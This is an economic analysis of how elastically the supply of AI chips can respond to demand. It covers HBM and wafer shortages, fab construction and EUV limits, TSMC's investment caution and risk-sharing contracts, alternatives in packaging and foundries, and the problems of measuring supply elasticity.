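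Outbidding such buyers is expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by the big cloud companies will rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, and that the share going to DRAM and flash storage will grow from 47 to 68 percent. On those figures, the money left for everything else, including processors and buildings, would shrink by about 9 percent in 2027. Much of the extra memory spending would cover higher prices rather than buy more memory.

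### Limits to outbidding

Long-term contracts keep much of the supply out of the bidding. Multiyear contracts and AI orders take up about half of memory makers' available capacity, according to Mediasat. 蘇 reports that memory makers are delivering what they promised PC makers for 2026 but may supply less in 2027. If contracts protected half of the other buyers' purchases, the demand elasticity in the formula would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. At an AI share of 60 percent, the residual elasticity would then be 0.33 instead of 0.5.

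Contracts also make it harder to judge the shortage from prices. 聯合新聞網 reports that price ceilings cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, and that PC and phone makers are paying close to the most they can afford. The slower price increases at the end of 2026 therefore don't mean memory has become easier to get.

Other buyers differ greatly in how much they can pay. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop is larger than the whole market's, partly because the prices of some models will rise above $200. Counterpoint expects Apple and Samsung each to lose only about 1 percent of their shipments in 2026. Apple and Qualcomm together provided about a third of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so AI companies are bidding for its wafers against some of the richest customers in the industry.

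The formula uses a constant demand elasticity, but the most price-sensitive buyers leave first. Those who remain are less willing to give up capacity, so the residual elasticity falls faster than in the table.

Switching also takes time, and is quickest within one company's orders. Nvidia's H200 and B200 use the same type of HBM stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. Making a different kind of wafer or memory takes longer because suppliers plan production well in advance, and IFP expects them to switch only if demand lasts. TSMC has described converting lines as "not free" but much easier for it than for others. It has not said how many months a conversion takes.

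Memory makers are producing more of the server modules that customers want, but 蘇 reports that they still cannot match supply to demand because components are short, packaging and testing capacity is limited, and wafer production is inflexible.

Losing access to other buyers' logic wafers may affect the supply of AI chips less than the fall in logic's elasticity from 4.5 to 0.2 suggests. The earlier calculation for a whole AI chip assumed an elasticity of 4 for logic, which is about right when AI's share is small. Replacing it with 0.2 lowers the finished chip's elasticity only from 0.27 to 0.23, because logic is a small part of the chip's cost and memory was already limiting supply. If AI companies get much more memory, the shortage of logic wafers will matter more.

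## Building new factories and deciding to invest in them

Once AI companies have outbid other buyers for all the capacity they will give up, further growth has to come from new factories. A chip factory, or fab, takes years to build and costs billions of dollars, most of which the owner can't recover if demand disappears. The long-run supply of chips therefore depends on how fast chipmakers can build fabs and how much risk they will take.

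### From an empty site to full output

Few sites are suitable for a new fab. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a modern fab needs ground free of earthquakes and vibration, around five million gallons of water a day and, at the leading edge, as much electricity as 50,000 homes. It also needs permits for the chemicals and gases it uses. Chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first, which makes the next expansion quicker.

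Contractors then build the shell and the cleanroom, the hall with filtered air where chips are made. The chipmaker has to order its tools well before the building is ready. Lead times for chipmaking equipment used to be three to six months and are now as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The wait for EUV lithography machines is much longer, and ASML is already taking orders for 2028.

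Installation is slow too. One EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML assembles and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, then reassembles and retests it at the customer's site. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, says this takes many months (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*).

Once the tools are running, engineers qualify the line by making test wafers until the results are reliable. Output then rises over a year or more as the company adds tools and reduces defects. TSMC began volume production on its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. The process brought in 3 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A new line is expensive to run at this stage. TSMC expected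 the 2-nanometre ramp to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. Its 3-nanometre process, in production since late 2022, was only then reaching the company's average margin.

TSMC's second factory in Arizona shows how long the steps after construction take. The building was complete by April 2026. *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (Lee, 2026) reported that TSMC planned to start moving tools in during the second half of the year. In October, the Taiwanese news site NOWnews reported that installation was under way and that production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. A third-quarter start would come more than a year after the building was finished. If the ramp takes the usual one to two years, the factory will reach full output between mid-2028 and late 2029.

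### Why published construction times differ

Published estimates of how long a fab takes range from under two years to seven, mostly because they use different start and end points.

| What the period covers | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to start of production | 1.6 to 2.1 years (regional averages) | VerWey |
| Building a new fab | 2 to 3 years | TSMC |
| Building it and ramping it up | 3 to 5 years | TSMC |
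| Developing a new process, building capacity and ramping up | 5 to 7 years | TSMC |

VerWey's figures cover 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, ranging from 584 in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. This excludes planning and permits, as well as the time from first production to full capacity, which may be long. The figures also exclude extensions to existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often build.

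The largest fabs in the sample, with room for at least 100,000 wafers a month, took about as long to build as the rest. This suggests that the sample isn't too optimistic for AI chips, even though many of its fabs are much simpler than today's. Location mattered more than size. In the United States, the average build time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while in Taiwan it was 642 days in the 2010s. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan.

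For a compute forecast, the most useful figure is usually TSMC's three to five years, because a factory that has just opened adds few chips. In January 2026, when TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, its CEO C.C. Wei said the money would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029 (Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). New construction therefore adds close to nothing to the elasticity of logic supply over a single year.

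### How fast each input can grow

Packaging capacity has grown fastest. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware reported TrendForce's estimate of around 75,000 in 2025 and its forecast of 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026. On those figures, capacity roughly doubles each year.

More recent industry estimates give just over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. The lower number for 2026 may be an average for the whole year, and the earlier estimate a figure for its end. A year that starts at 75,000 and ends at 125,000 averages about 100,000, so the expansion hasn't necessarily slipped. The 2027 target is similarly uncertain. It implies growth of 114 percent if both new figures are yearly averages, but only about 80 percent if 227,000 is for the end of the year and capacity was 125,000 twelve months earlier.

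TSMC's own figures are growth rates. Lee reports capacity growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, while the Taipei Times, covering the same event, reports 90 percent. Over five years, 80 percent annual growth multiplies capacity by about 19, and 90 percent by about 25.

Packaging can expand this fast because it is much simpler than making the chips. It is also cheaper. TSMC set aside 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 investment for advanced processes, and 10 to 20 percent for packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

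Chip output may grow more slowly than packaging capacity, though. Newer packages are larger, so fewer fit on a wafer, and they take longer to test. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as much testing time as the previous generation, and Rubin could need up to seven times as much. At that upper limit, the same equipment could test only a seventh as many chips.

Logic capacity takes longer to add. TSMC plans to expand capacity for its 2-nanometre process and the next one, A16, by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, almost tripling it. NOWnews reports that 2-nanometre capacity will more than double in 2027 alone. If both figures describe the same plan, growth in 2028 would be below 45 percent, but TSMC gave the first in May and the second in October, and may have raised its plans in between. High percentage growth is also easier because these processes are new and start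 from a small base.

The 3-nanometre process, which most new AI chips use, is further along. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size, but it has made an exception for this one. New 3-nanometre factories are due to start production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona a few months later. More are due to follow in Tainan and Japan in 2028. Each will need time to ramp up, so most of the extra wafers should arrive in 2028 or later.

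There are fewer public figures for memory. Memory makers need cleanrooms and lithography machines just as TSMC does, and ASML expects its sales of memory-related equipment to rise by about 75 percent in 2026. But Micron has said it can supply only half to two thirds of what some key customers want, even with higher investment. SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage lasting until 2030 also suggests that memory makers don't expect new factories to close the gap soon.

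### EUV machines

Memory and logic makers both depend on ASML for EUV machines. The standard type is low-NA, and few factories yet use the newer, more precise type, high-NA. ASML shipped 44 low-NA machines in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) announced capacity for around 65 that year and 30 percent more, or about 85, in 2027. It said it was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110.

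By October ASML had concluded that even this wouldn't fully meet demand, according to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. In *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, Lapedus (2026) quotes a TD Cowen analyst who estimated that TSMC wanted about 45 machines in 2027 but might get 38 of 88.

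ASML's plans changed little as large numbers of orders came in. In April it expected to ship 60 machines in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, according to SemiWiki. By July it had raised its 2027 capacity estimate by 6 percent, to about 85.

Much of the difficulty lies with ASML's own suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that ASML's annual report describes its output as limited by the capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, its only supplier of mirrors and other critical optics. Zeiss can build the optical columns only at Oberkochen and Wetzlar. It is adding about 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen, but staff moved into the first finished building four years after construction began.

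The mirrors take months to make. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18, so 65 machines need nearly 1,200. The light source, which fires a laser at droplets of tin, comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego that has a long supply chain of its own. Patel says ASML depends on more than 10,000 suppliers in total.

Zeiss disputes that it will be a bottleneck. It is building capacity at another site and says it can expand further if necessary (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). EUV supply may be less rigid than it looks. In early 2026, Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion, but ASML's plans would now take it past that in 2028.

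ASML could do this partly because it had prepared. At the height of the pandemic boom it could meet only about half of demand, so it planned extra capacity that it could activate when needed, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. The current increase is therefore a response to that shortage as well as to AI.

Chipmakers can also get more from each machine. A model due in early 2027 processes 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If all 85 machines made that year were the new model, they would process as many wafers as about 96 current ones. Upgrading machines already in factories adds capacity even sooner.

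ASML's 30 percent growth is in machines made per year, while TSMC's 70 percent is in total capacity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Adding 65 in 2026 and 85 in 2027 would increase the total by roughly a quarter each year. TSMC can expand 2-nanometre production faster than that by using a large share of the new machines for it, but the industry's total EUV production can't grow much faster unless the machines become more productive.

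Higher prices would do little to speed up the production of lithography machines. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million, and Patel calculates that the machines needed to make a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore afford to pay far more for the machines, but Zeiss would still need time to train specialists and make mirrors.

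### TSMC's investment

TSMC's spending on factories and equipment jumped in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, and then stayed roughly flat, with small falls in 2023 and 2024. It rose 37 percent to $41 billion in 2025, bringing the total for 2023 through 2025 to $101 billion. In July 2026 the company raised its budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50 percent more than it spent in 2025, and in October it left that range unchanged.

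Analysts expect the increases to continue. Forecasts for 2027 include $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, against a consensus of $75 billion, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, up from the four or five it used to have under construction. It has also promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion, but has not set a fixed schedule. Wei said the timing would depend on the market.

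Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, blames the current shortage on the flat years. It argues that TSMC didn't believe in the AI boom when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it never started the factories that should have opened by now. This argument fits the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 better than the earlier shortages of packaging and memory, which more logic fabs would not have eased.

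TSMC has since had to revise its plans quickly. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) reports that, according to senior TSMC executive Cliff Hou, the company's equipment needs had risen by July 2026 to 1.9 times its estimate from the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, TSMC raised its 2026 budget by only about 15 percent. The two numbers may cover different years, since much of the equipment could be for delivery in 2027 or later.

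In July TSMC told analysts that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by December Wei was blaming equipment makers for the wafer shortage. TSMC reportedly placed its 2026 tool orders at existing prices, without the usual negotiation over discounts and extra features, because getting the tools on time mattered more. Economists call this kind of extra expense from growing quickly an adjustment cost.

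### Why producers hold back

TSMC has been cautious about building even though customers are asking for every wafer it can make. Almost all of a foundry's costs are for factories and equipment, which it pays for before it sells anything, and those costs don't fall when orders do. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about investing more than $50 billion and that careless spending would be a disaster for the company.

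Chipmakers recover little of what they paid for equipment when they sell it. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that Intel had sold older tools for "pennies on the dollar". Intel was then short of the capacity it had scrapped, so a company can also regret cutting too much capacity.

Memory makers have repeatedly built factories when prices were high, then seen prices collapse when the new factories opened together. They made heavy losses in 2023, after demand for phones and PCs fell from its pandemic peak, and had little reason to start new factories as the AI boom began. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, says chip companies fear having capacity they can't use seven or eight years from now.

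Orders are an unreliable guide to demand, especially in a shortage. Suppose a company needs 100 chips but expects its supplier to deliver only half of what it orders, so it orders 200, or 100 from each of two suppliers. Producers then receive orders for twice the real demand. If they build enough capacity to fill those orders, deliveries catch up, customers cancel the extra orders, and half the new capacity has no buyers. Rasgon thinks chip companies have practically no idea what final demand is.

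Customers' forecasts can add up to more than the market will need even if nobody pads an order. If three AI companies each sincerely expect to win half the market, the forecasts they give suppliers will total 150 percent of it. Wei made this point in July, when he said he believed every customer was telling him the truth but their forecasts couldn't all be right. TSMC therefore talks to its customers' customers and checks the progress of data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

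Caution can accumulate along the supply chain. Patel says that each company tends to build a little less than its customer wants, because it is less convinced that AI demand will last. If, for illustration, Nvidia orders 90 percent of what AI companies want, and TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 90 percent of what their customer orders, Zeiss prepares for only 66 percent of the original demand. Zeiss is also among the slowest to expand, so a low estimate there takes longest to correct.

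A lack of competition makes it easier for TSMC to invest cautiously, since it loses few customers when it builds too little. Cloud companies bear most of the loss, in revenue they could have earned with more chips. Stratechery argues that only a strong rival would make TSMC invest much faster. In April, Wei said TSMC planned capacity around customers' demand and not its competitors, but in July he said it always considered the competition.

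AI spending itself could also fall. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quoted a market analyst who warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed down because of funding costs or delays to new AI models. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily mean that orders are falling, and TSMC still expected its spending to rise. Wei has said he expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

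### When it pays to wait

A producer can expect a factory to be profitable and still be right to delay building it. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion. It will earn $35 billion over its life if AI demand stays strong, which has a 60 percent chance, and $5 billion if demand collapses. Building now has an expected profit of $3 billion.

The company could instead wait a year and build only if demand is strong. If it did build, the fab would open a year late and the company would miss $5 billion of earnings. A third choice is to put up the building now, for $4 billion, and order the $16 billion of tools a year later if demand holds up. All the numbers are illustrative and ignore interest.

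| Choice | Profit if demand stays strong | Profit if demand collapses | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $15 billion | −$15 billion | $3 billion |
| Wait a year | $10 billion | 0 | $6 billion |
| Build the shell, order tools later | $15 billion | −$4 billion | $7.4 billion |

Waiting is worth twice as much as building now because it avoids the $15 billion loss. Building the whole factory at once would make sense only if the company were more than 75 percent sure that demand would last. If the company couldn't wait, it would need to be only more than 50 percent sure.

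Higher prices don't necessarily change the decision. Suppose they raise the fab's lifetime earnings in the good case to $40 billion, including $6 billion in the first year. The expected profit from building immediately doubles to $6 billion, but waiting is now worth $8.4 billion. Producers respond to how long they expect high prices to last, so a sharp rise in this year's price may bring very little new construction.

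Building the shell first is the best choice in the table. This is realistic because equipment makes up most of a fab's cost, over 80 percent according to Exyte and 60 to 80 percent by VerWey's figures. But it works only if the tools arrive on time. If ordering late delays the opening by a year, the expected profit falls from $7.4 billion to $4.4 billion, which is less than the expected profit from waiting. With EUV orders already running into 2028, chipmakers have to commit to some of their most expensive equipment before they know whether they will need it.

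### Who carries the risk

Buyers can persuade producers to build sooner by taking on some of the possible loss. In the example, suppose a customer promises to pay the producer $10 billion if demand collapses. The producer's loss in that case falls from $15 billion to $5 billion, and its expected profit from building now rises from $3 billion to $7 billion, more than the $6 billion expected from waiting. Any guarantee above $7.5 billion would make the expected profit from building now higher than from waiting.

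The $10 billion guarantee costs the customer $4 billion on average and gets it chips a year earlier. An AI company that expects to earn a lot from those chips may find this cheap. The guarantee shifts some of the risk to the company most confident in AI demand, but doesn't eliminate it.

A long-term contract works like this guarantee if the customer has to pay even when it no longer wants the chips. Patel says Nvidia got ahead of Google and Amazon at TSMC by placing orders it couldn't cancel, and possibly by paying deposits. When Google later asked for more, TSMC could offer only about 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. SK Hynix's long-term contracts for 2027 and 2028 should likewise make it safer to add memory capacity, though this depends on how easily customers can back out.

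These commitments also affect companies further up the supply chain. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that chipmakers were expanding faster because their customers had signed long-term commitments. TSMC has made a similar commitment to one of its suppliers, signing a five-year, $2 billion contract with GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, for the interposers used in CoWoS. Production should increase in the first half of 2028.

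With a prepayment, the producer gets the money before it builds, so it needs to borrow less and doesn't have to collect later from a customer that may be in trouble. A customer can also pay for the production line. If it bought all the tools in the example, it would pay $16 billion of the $20 billion, and the producer could lose no more than the $4 billion it spent on the building. Sharing the investment this way is easiest when one customer will use most of the output, as may be the case with the packaging capacity that Nvidia is adding with the Taiwanese company SPIL.

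A customer's promise to pay later is worth less if the downturn that leaves the factory empty would also leave the customer without money. Many AI companies are in this position because they rely on investors to cover their spending. Patel recalls that for about four months suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, and changed their minds after it raised more money. If investors lose confidence in AI, new contracts may become harder to sign well before any chipmaker sees its orders fall.

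## Switching suppliers, processes and chip designs

With new factories years away, AI companies also look for ways around shortages. They can buy the same input from another supplier, switch to a different input or process, or get more useful work out of the chips they can make. All of these make the supply of compute more elastic, but some take years while others need only new software.

### How few suppliers there are

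Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each step of the supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, in percent. It is 10,000 for a single supplier and 1,000 for ten equal ones. In HBM, the leader has about 57 percent of the market. If the other two suppliers have 22 and 21 percent, the index is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, the figure Akimitsu reports. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

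Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated.

| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

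For the most advanced logic chips, Akimitsu gives only a share by country: 92 percent of production is in Taiwan.

Supply can be elastic even when the index is high. TSMC does nearly all CoWoS packaging, yet it has roughly doubled its capacity each year, while three companies make HBM and all of them are sold out. The index shows how little a buyer can do if its main supplier fails or a government cuts off the supply. Akimitsu argues that when an input makes up very little of a product's cost, losing the supply is a much bigger danger than a price increase. One example is China's roughly 99 percent share of the production of gallium, a metal used in some chips.

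### Japan's 2019 export controls

South Korean chipmakers faced this danger in July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had used as forced labour. Japan announced that its exporters would need a permit for every shipment of three chemicals to South Korea: photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography), hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a heat-resistant plastic). Japan never blocked exports, but Korean companies couldn't be sure that supplies would continue.

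*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) treats the announcement as a natural experiment because it affected three inputs at once. The study uses Korean customs data for the 18 months before the announcement and the 18 months starting in July 2019.

| Chemical | Japan's share of imports before | Change in imports from Japan, July 2019 | Average change over 18 months | Japan's share after |
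|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% | +92% | +10% | 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | +9% | −17% | 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | −83% | −88% | 10.9% |

Korean companies had almost nowhere else to buy photoresist, so they stockpiled it. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth from a Japanese-owned supplier in Belgium. The table leaves out those imports because they weren't really a new source. With hydrogen fluoride, companies switched to other suppliers, including Korean ones. China's share of imports rose by about 20 percentage points, although the value of Chinese shipments also fell.

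Kim explains the difference with a model in which the permits have two opposite effects. The paperwork makes Japanese chemicals more expensive, which encourages companies to buy elsewhere, but the risk that a permit will be refused encourages them to stockpile the Japanese chemicals. Kim estimates that risk from the number of news articles about the dispute and finds that it peaked at about 45 percent in early August 2019. In the model, companies stockpile an input if Japan supplies nearly all of it and switch suppliers if Japan's share is smaller. Kim gets similar results even after assuming that all three chemicals are equally easy to replace.

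Japan's initial share can't be the whole explanation, though. It was almost the same for fluorinated polyimide and hydrogen fluoride, yet imports of fluorinated polyimide fell by 17 percent and imports of hydrogen fluoride by 88 percent. Some of the sudden drop in hydrogen fluoride may also reflect shipments delayed while waiting for permits rather than a switch to other suppliers.

AI companies depend on TSMC and ASML about as heavily as Korean chipmakers depended on Japanese photoresist, so Kim's results suggest they would respond to a threat to their supply by stockpiling. But they can stockpile only finished goods that are available to buy, and when factories are already full, a rush to build stocks mostly raises prices.

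### Moving a design to another foundry

An AI company that can't get enough wafers from TSMC has to rework its chip design before Samsung or Intel can make it. Engineers design a chip for one process, using that foundry's design rules and its models of how the transistors behave. Another foundry's transistors have different sizes and speeds, so the engineers have to redo the layout, replace ready-made blocks such as memory interfaces, and test everything again. Power delivery can also differ. Tom's Hardware explains that Intel's 18A process supplies power from the back of the wafer, while TSMC's 2-nanometre process doesn't.

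According to 3DTested, C.C. Wei of TSMC said in January 2026 that customers need two to three years to learn to use a leading-edge process fully and design a product for it, then another one to two years to ramp up production. Wei has an interest in making it sound hard to leave TSMC, but if his estimate is right, switching foundries takes three to five years, about as long as building a new factory and bringing it to full output. A company can prepare a second version of its chip in advance, but it then pays for much of the design work twice.

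The other foundries are also much smaller than TSMC. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 at $33.7 billion, compared with $4.5 billion for Intel's foundry business and $3.4 billion for Samsung's. Most of Intel's foundry revenue comes from making its own processors. Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) show that outside customers accounted for only $293 million of the foundry's $5.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Intel couldn't meet demand for its own products, so it had little capacity for other customers.

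Intel could become a more serious alternative with its next process, 14A. It plans trial production of its own chips in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. It expected to have a nearly complete design kit ready in October 2026. By Wei's estimate, a customer that started designing then would reach high volume between late 2029 and late 2031.

### Other ways to package a chip

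Packaging is easier to switch, because a company can keep buying its logic dies from TSMC and have someone else join them to the memory. The main alternative to CoWoS is Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). Intel puts small silicon bridges into the package's base only where two chips need a fast connection, instead of using a large interposer as CoWoS does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*, this uses less silicon, and Intel has made EMIB packages in volume since 2017. The newest version, EMIB-T, carries power vertically through the bridges, which helps with large AI chips.

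Google has reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS for its ninth-generation TPU (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). In late 2026, Intel announced that the first customers had finished EMIB-T designs and that it had qualified HBM from three suppliers. 聯合新聞網's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位* reports that Intel plans to increase production quickly in 2027 and to spend $2.7 billion over two years to equip a plant in Malaysia. Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* notes that finishing a design doesn't mean mass production has begun. Packaging capacity can also take a long time to build. Construction of the Malaysian plant began in late 2021, and its first phase was due to start only at the end of 2026.

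TSMC has more experience than Intel with very large packages. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported yields above 98 percent for a version of CoWoS that covers 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Intel says it has begun producing packages of nine times that area and that yields are ahead of its target, but production could still ramp up slowly for its first customers. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Wei said yes in October when asked whether TSMC would help customers who couldn't get enough of Intel's EMIB-T packaging. If many customers needed that help at once, they would again have to wait for CoWoS capacity.

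The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that ASE and Amkor, the two biggest specialist packaging companies, will process 466,000 wafers with methods similar to CoWoS in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Most of the growth comes from AMD and Nvidia server processors, not AI chips, but it leaves more of TSMC's capacity for AI. The forecast, in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, includes dates for several of the alternatives.

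| Method | Company | Timing | Expected volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | TSMC | In mass production | 2.165 million wafers of demand in 2027 |
| Similar methods | ASE and Amkor | Expanding in 2027 | 466,000 wafers of demand in 2027 |
| EMIB-M | Intel | Some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips, first half of 2027 | No figure |
| EMIB-T | Intel | Google's ninth-generation TPU, first half of 2028 | No figure |
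| Panel-level packaging | Powertech | AMD's Venice server processor, second half of 2027 | No figure |

Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less space at the edges when packages are large. TSMC is speeding up work on its own version, CoPoS, according to *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026).

DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end AI chips shipped to data centres in 2027. Squaring that share gives a concentration index of at least 7,360, so packaging would still be close to a monopoly. Alternatives to TSMC should matter more in 2028, when Google's new TPU arrives and Intel's Malaysian plant has more of its equipment.

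More packaging capacity also increases demand for TSMC's wafers. In July, TSMC told analysts that competitors in packaging would help its wafer business grow because packaging was still in short supply (call summarized in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Wafers and memory are also scarce, so EMIB can add only as many AI chips as their supply allows.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

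Google and Amazon design AI chips partly to avoid relying on Nvidia or paying its prices. These chips give AI developers an alternative but use the same scarce inputs. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google design its TPUs, to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, almost as many as the 400,000 that Nvidia is adding that year. Replacing an Nvidia chip with a TPU therefore eases the shortage only if the TPU does more work with the same inputs or uses a different process, such as EMIB.

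Avoiding Nvidia's profit margin lets a buyer spend more on components. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of the price of its chips, so $40 billion spent with Nvidia pays for about $10 billion of production. If Google's design partners kept only half, an illustrative figure, the same $40 billion would pay for $20 billion. Google could get twice as many chips if it were the only company to switch. If every AI company switched, spending on components would double, which in the earlier three-input example bought only about 15 percent more chips. Most of Nvidia's former profit would go to memory makers and other suppliers.

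### Getting more work from each chip

AI companies can also keep old chips running for longer, but this adds little compute because the installed stock has grown so fast. If additions keep doubling every nine months, chips more than three years old make up only about 6 percent of total computing capacity, so a company that kept them all would have less than 7 percent more compute than if it scrapped them at three years. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, which matters where power is scarce.

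Another option is to design chips with less memory. Cutting the HBM in each chip by a quarter would let the same supply of HBM go into a third more chips, if there were enough wafers and packaging. Whether this helps depends on the task. Suppose an AI model needs 2,304 gigabytes of memory, exactly what eight of Nvidia's B300s have. With a quarter less memory per chip, it would need eleven chips. Each copy of the model would have more processors, but the same supply of HBM couldn't run any more copies. Smaller memories help mainly with work limited by arithmetic, and designers have to choose the memory size years before the chips ship.

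Better algorithms can help much sooner, because they also work on chips that are already installed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) that its new design made the key-value cache 93.3 percent smaller than in its previous large model. This cache stores data about the preceding text while a language model writes, and it takes up a lot of HBM. Training also took 42.5 percent fewer processor hours for the same amount of text, so the same chips could train on about 74 percent more text in the same time. The comparison is with DeepSeek's older, less efficient design, so other companies might not have gained as much.

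That saving came before memory became the main bottleneck, so the high memory prices of 2026 can't have caused it. Researchers look for better algorithms even when chips are plentiful, and only the extra effort they make because chips are expensive counts as substitution.

Greater efficiency can reduce or increase the demand for chips, depending on how much demand for AI tasks responds to price. Suppose a new algorithm halves both the compute needed for a task and the task's price. If the price elasticity of demand for AI tasks is 0.5, people use 41 percent more of them and AI companies need 29 percent fewer chips. If the elasticity is 1.5, people use 2.8 times as many tasks and AI companies need 41 percent more chips.

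## Measured elasticities and why they are hard to measure

Most of the elasticities used so far are assumptions, because no published study appears to have measured the price elasticity of supply for AI chips, HBM or advanced packaging. Even *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation and the economy, assumes how steeply costs rise when compute grows quickly. Economists have measured other elasticities in the chip industry, mainly how buyers of wafers and memory respond to prices and how easily manufacturers switch inputs.

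### Why prices and quantities aren't enough

Dividing the percentage growth in output by the percentage rise in price gives the supply elasticity only if the supply curve has not shifted. Each year's price and output show the point where that year's supply and demand curves cross, so the points for successive years lie along the supply curve if only demand changes, and along the demand curve if only supply changes. In the chip industry both change every year, as AI companies want more chips and manufacturers open factories and improve yields, so a line through the points is neither curve. Economists call this the identification problem.

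Suppose chip output rises 60 percent in a year and the price rises 10 percent. The supply elasticity appears to be 4.9. But if factories planned years earlier would have added 40 percent at the old price, the higher price raised output by only another 14 percent (1.6 divided by 1.4), and the elasticity is 1.4. With slower demand growth, the price might have fallen while output rose, and the first calculation would have given a negative elasticity.

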